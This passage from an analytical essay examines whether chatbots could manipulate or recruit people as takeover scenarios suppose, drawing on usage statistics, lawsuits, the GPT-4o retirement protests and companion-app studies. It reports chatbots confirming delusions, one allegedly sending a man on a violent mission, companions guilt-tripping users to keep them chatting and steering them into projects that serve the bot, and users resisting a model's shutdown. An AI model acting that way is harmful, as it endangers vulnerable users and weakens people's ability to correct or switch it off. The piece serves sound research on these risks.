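| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people |
| Severe risk of false beliefs (Anthropic) | 0.076% of conversations | 76,000 per 100 million |
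| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs (Anthropic) | 0.048% of conversations | 48,000 per 100 million |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values (Anthropic) | 0.018% of conversations | 18,000 per 100 million |

OpenAI's groups overlap, so adding them up would double-count. Both companies were also looking for something very rare, so even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms. Anthropic's classifier usually came within one step of a human's rating, but the scale had only four steps.

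The main limitation of these counts is that they don't show what caused the distress. Roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, which is several times the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a week. In American government surveys, more than 1% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. A service with 800 million users would therefore have hundreds of thousands of users in crisis even if it had never harmed anyone.

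The attachment figure is harder to explain away this way, because attachment to ChatGPT could not exist without ChatGPT. OpenAI looked for people whose attachment seemed to come at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. If 1% of those 1.2 million people would do something risky for the chatbot, that would be 12,000 people. The 1% is hypothetical, however, and neither company has published an estimate of the real share.

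In Anthropic's examples, some users asked a chatbot what to write to a romantic partner, sent its messages word for word, and came back for the next instruction. Some later regretted it, saying the messages hadn't sounded like them. A much smaller group called the AI "Master" or something similar and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Signs of actual harm were more common where users treated the AI as an authority or were attached to it.

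In the conversations that risked false beliefs, the AI usually confirmed a suspicion the user brought, such as that relatives were spying on them, and seldom invented the falsehood itself. After the AI enthusiastically agreed, the user came back with a bigger suspicion. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, so a chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to encourage delusions because people like it when it agrees.

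### Delusions and lawsuits

Doctors have begun to describe patients whose delusions developed in conversation with a chatbot. In a case that the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues published in 2025, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through an AI. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged her and told her she wasn't crazy. But she had also gone without sleep, was taking a prescribed stimulant, and had a history of depression and anxiety. Doctors can't tell from one case which of these mattered, or whether she would have become ill without the chatbot.

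Danish researchers led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose notes suggested that a chatbot had made their illness worse, often by reinforcing a delusion. That is fewer than one in 1,000, and all of the patients were already ill. The true number is probably higher, since doctors rarely asked about chatbots. But the search could not identify patients who would have been worse off without a chatbot.

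Lawsuits make stronger claims, but on weaker evidence. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three new suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Cole (2026), in *Tell Everyone*, describes the suicide of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old who had allegedly come to rely on ChatGPT emotionally. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. These are allegations, and the lawyers who write a complaint choose the most damaging passages from what may be thousands of pages of conversation, before the company has responded.

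The users in these lawsuits also differ in how vulnerable they were beforehand. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened his existing delusions. In Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, parents say their 13-year-old daughter was healthy before Google's Gemini led her into a "life-threatening obsession". The parents' claim, if true, would matter more to takeover scenarios, because an AI that could manipulate only people who were already seriously ill would have few potential recruits.

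Counting such cases can't settle whether chatbots cause them. Worldwide, about nine people per 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 people in a group of 800 million would die by suicide each year, and many of them would have talked with a chatbot in their last weeks simply because so many people do. A few dozen lawsuits are compatible with chatbots causing many deaths, causing very few, or even preventing more than they cause. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and didn't use chatbots.

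### Errands in the physical world

Most of the lawsuits describe people who harmed themselves, but the cases in which a chatbot allegedly sent someone to do something matter more for takeover scenarios.

In March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google. According to the complaint, Gavalas came to believe within about two months that Gemini was his conscious wife, and Gemini gave him missions. In September 2025 it allegedly sent him to a storage facility near Miami's airport, where a truck was supposed to arrive with a humanoid robot, and encouraged him to stop the truck and destroy it, along with any witnesses. He drove there with knives and tactical gear, but no truck came. He killed himself a few days later. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times.

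If the complaint is accurate, a chatbot persuaded a man to risk prison and his life for it. Weeks of conversation might be able to do that even though Caplan's ten words couldn't. Gemini would also have done more than agree with Gavalas, since it allegedly supplied the place, the target and the plan. Judging how far he led the story himself would require the full record.

The mission also served no purpose outside the story, because there was no truck and no robot. An AI with a real aim would need instructions that matched the real world and a recruit steady enough to carry them out. The beliefs that made Gavalas willing to go would have made him an unreliable accomplice, and someone driving around an airport with knives could easily attract the police.

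A less dramatic case is better documented, because Reuters journalists read the conversation. In March 2025 a flirtatious Meta chatbot told Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, that it was real and invited him to visit it at an address in New York. Wongbandue had been mentally impaired since a stroke several years earlier. His family tried to stop him from going, but he set out anyway, fell on the way to the train and died of his injuries. A visit would have gained the chatbot nothing, and it presumably produced the invitation because that fitted the flirtation.

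### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

Attachment has also led people to act together. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model with a reputation for warmth and flattery, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the loss as a bereavement. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users organised again, with petitions and threats to cancel their subscriptions. The company said that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which probably meant several hundred thousand people. It retired the model in February despite the protests.

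Users had reacted in a similar way before. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts how the companion app Replika changed its characters' behaviour without warning in 2023. The share of posts about mental health on its users' forum rose fivefold, but only from 0.13% to 0.65%. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites an analysis of an online community for people with AI partners, which also found grief when companies replaced a model. It also cites positive findings, including Replika users who said that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide.

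The GPT-4o campaigns matter because many takeover scenarios leave people a last chance to switch the AI off. When OpenAI tried to withdraw the model, users objected, and it stayed available for another six months. GPT-4o didn't need to plan this, and there is no sign that it did.

However, OpenAI gave up little by keeping GPT-4o, since it had a commercial reason to please its subscribers and nobody had shown that the model was plotting anything. When the company cared enough, it retired the model despite the protests, and several hundred thousand users scattered around the world couldn't stop it. On the committee in *AI 2027*, just a few people attached to the AI could have changed the vote.

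### Agreement and steering

Critics of takeover scenarios can accept nearly all of these cases and reply that the chatbots mostly followed their users' lead, telling them what they wanted to hear. A chatbot's encouragement may make someone who already suspects his family more suspicious, but it doesn't follow that the same chatbot could make him suspect a person of its own choosing, or persuade an engineer who is happy at work to betray an employer. Users also grow fond of these chatbots because they are agreeable, so a companion that started pushing its own agenda might lose that affection. The users whom Velez and colleagues' assistant tried to steer were slightly less willing to keep using it.

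Defenders can answer that a persuader starts by agreeing, as "Emily" and other romance fraudsters did. An AI could also agree with millions of people and make requests only of those whose wishes already suited its plans, so it wouldn't have to steer everybody. In the petition experiments, likewise, the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause.

Companions already seem to steer people to keep talking to them. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe companions that voiced needs of their own and made the users feel responsible. One user's companion constantly asked for reassurance that she loved it. When another user's parents didn't want her to go to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious the experience was to her.

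Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School tested this kind of pressure in 2025. They found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of goodbyes with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In controlled chats, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many further messages. People often stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The manipulation worked, but it kept people chatting for only a few more minutes.

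There are hints that some chatbots pursue more ambitious goals. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez collected public posts by people who had formed intense partnerships with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. Many campaigned for AI rights or published text meant to bring out the same personality in other people's chatbots. Lopez argues that the chatbots often drew their users into these projects. The posts can't show whether the user or the chatbot first suggested a project, and people who publish such posts aren't typical users. But the projects tended to benefit the chatbot's persona, which one wouldn't expect from flattery alone.

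An experiment could distinguish between the two readings. Researchers would give people a companion for several months and randomly assign it a harmless goal, such as getting its user to take up one of two hobbies or support one of two charities. They would then count how many users made the choice their companion had been told to encourage, and compare them with people who got the same request from a stranger. The trial by Gressel and colleagues was a small version of this, with 22 people over one week.

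Until someone runs the full version, the usage data allow only a rough guess about the people a plot would need. Suppose 1,000 people have the access to release a confined AI, and 0.15% of them are heavily attached to a chatbot, the same share as among ChatGPT's weekly users. The chance that at least one of them is attached would be

1 − 0.9985^1000 ≈ 78%.

The real share could be higher, because people who build AI use it a great deal, and heavy AI users in Kirk and colleagues' survey were 11 times as likely as others to have turned to AI for company. It could also be lower, because people who build AI know how it works. Being attached to a chatbot is very different from being willing to commit a crime, and the chatbot might be a rival company's. But a laboratory that screens its staff for debts and foreign contacts would have reason to ask about attachment to chatbots too.
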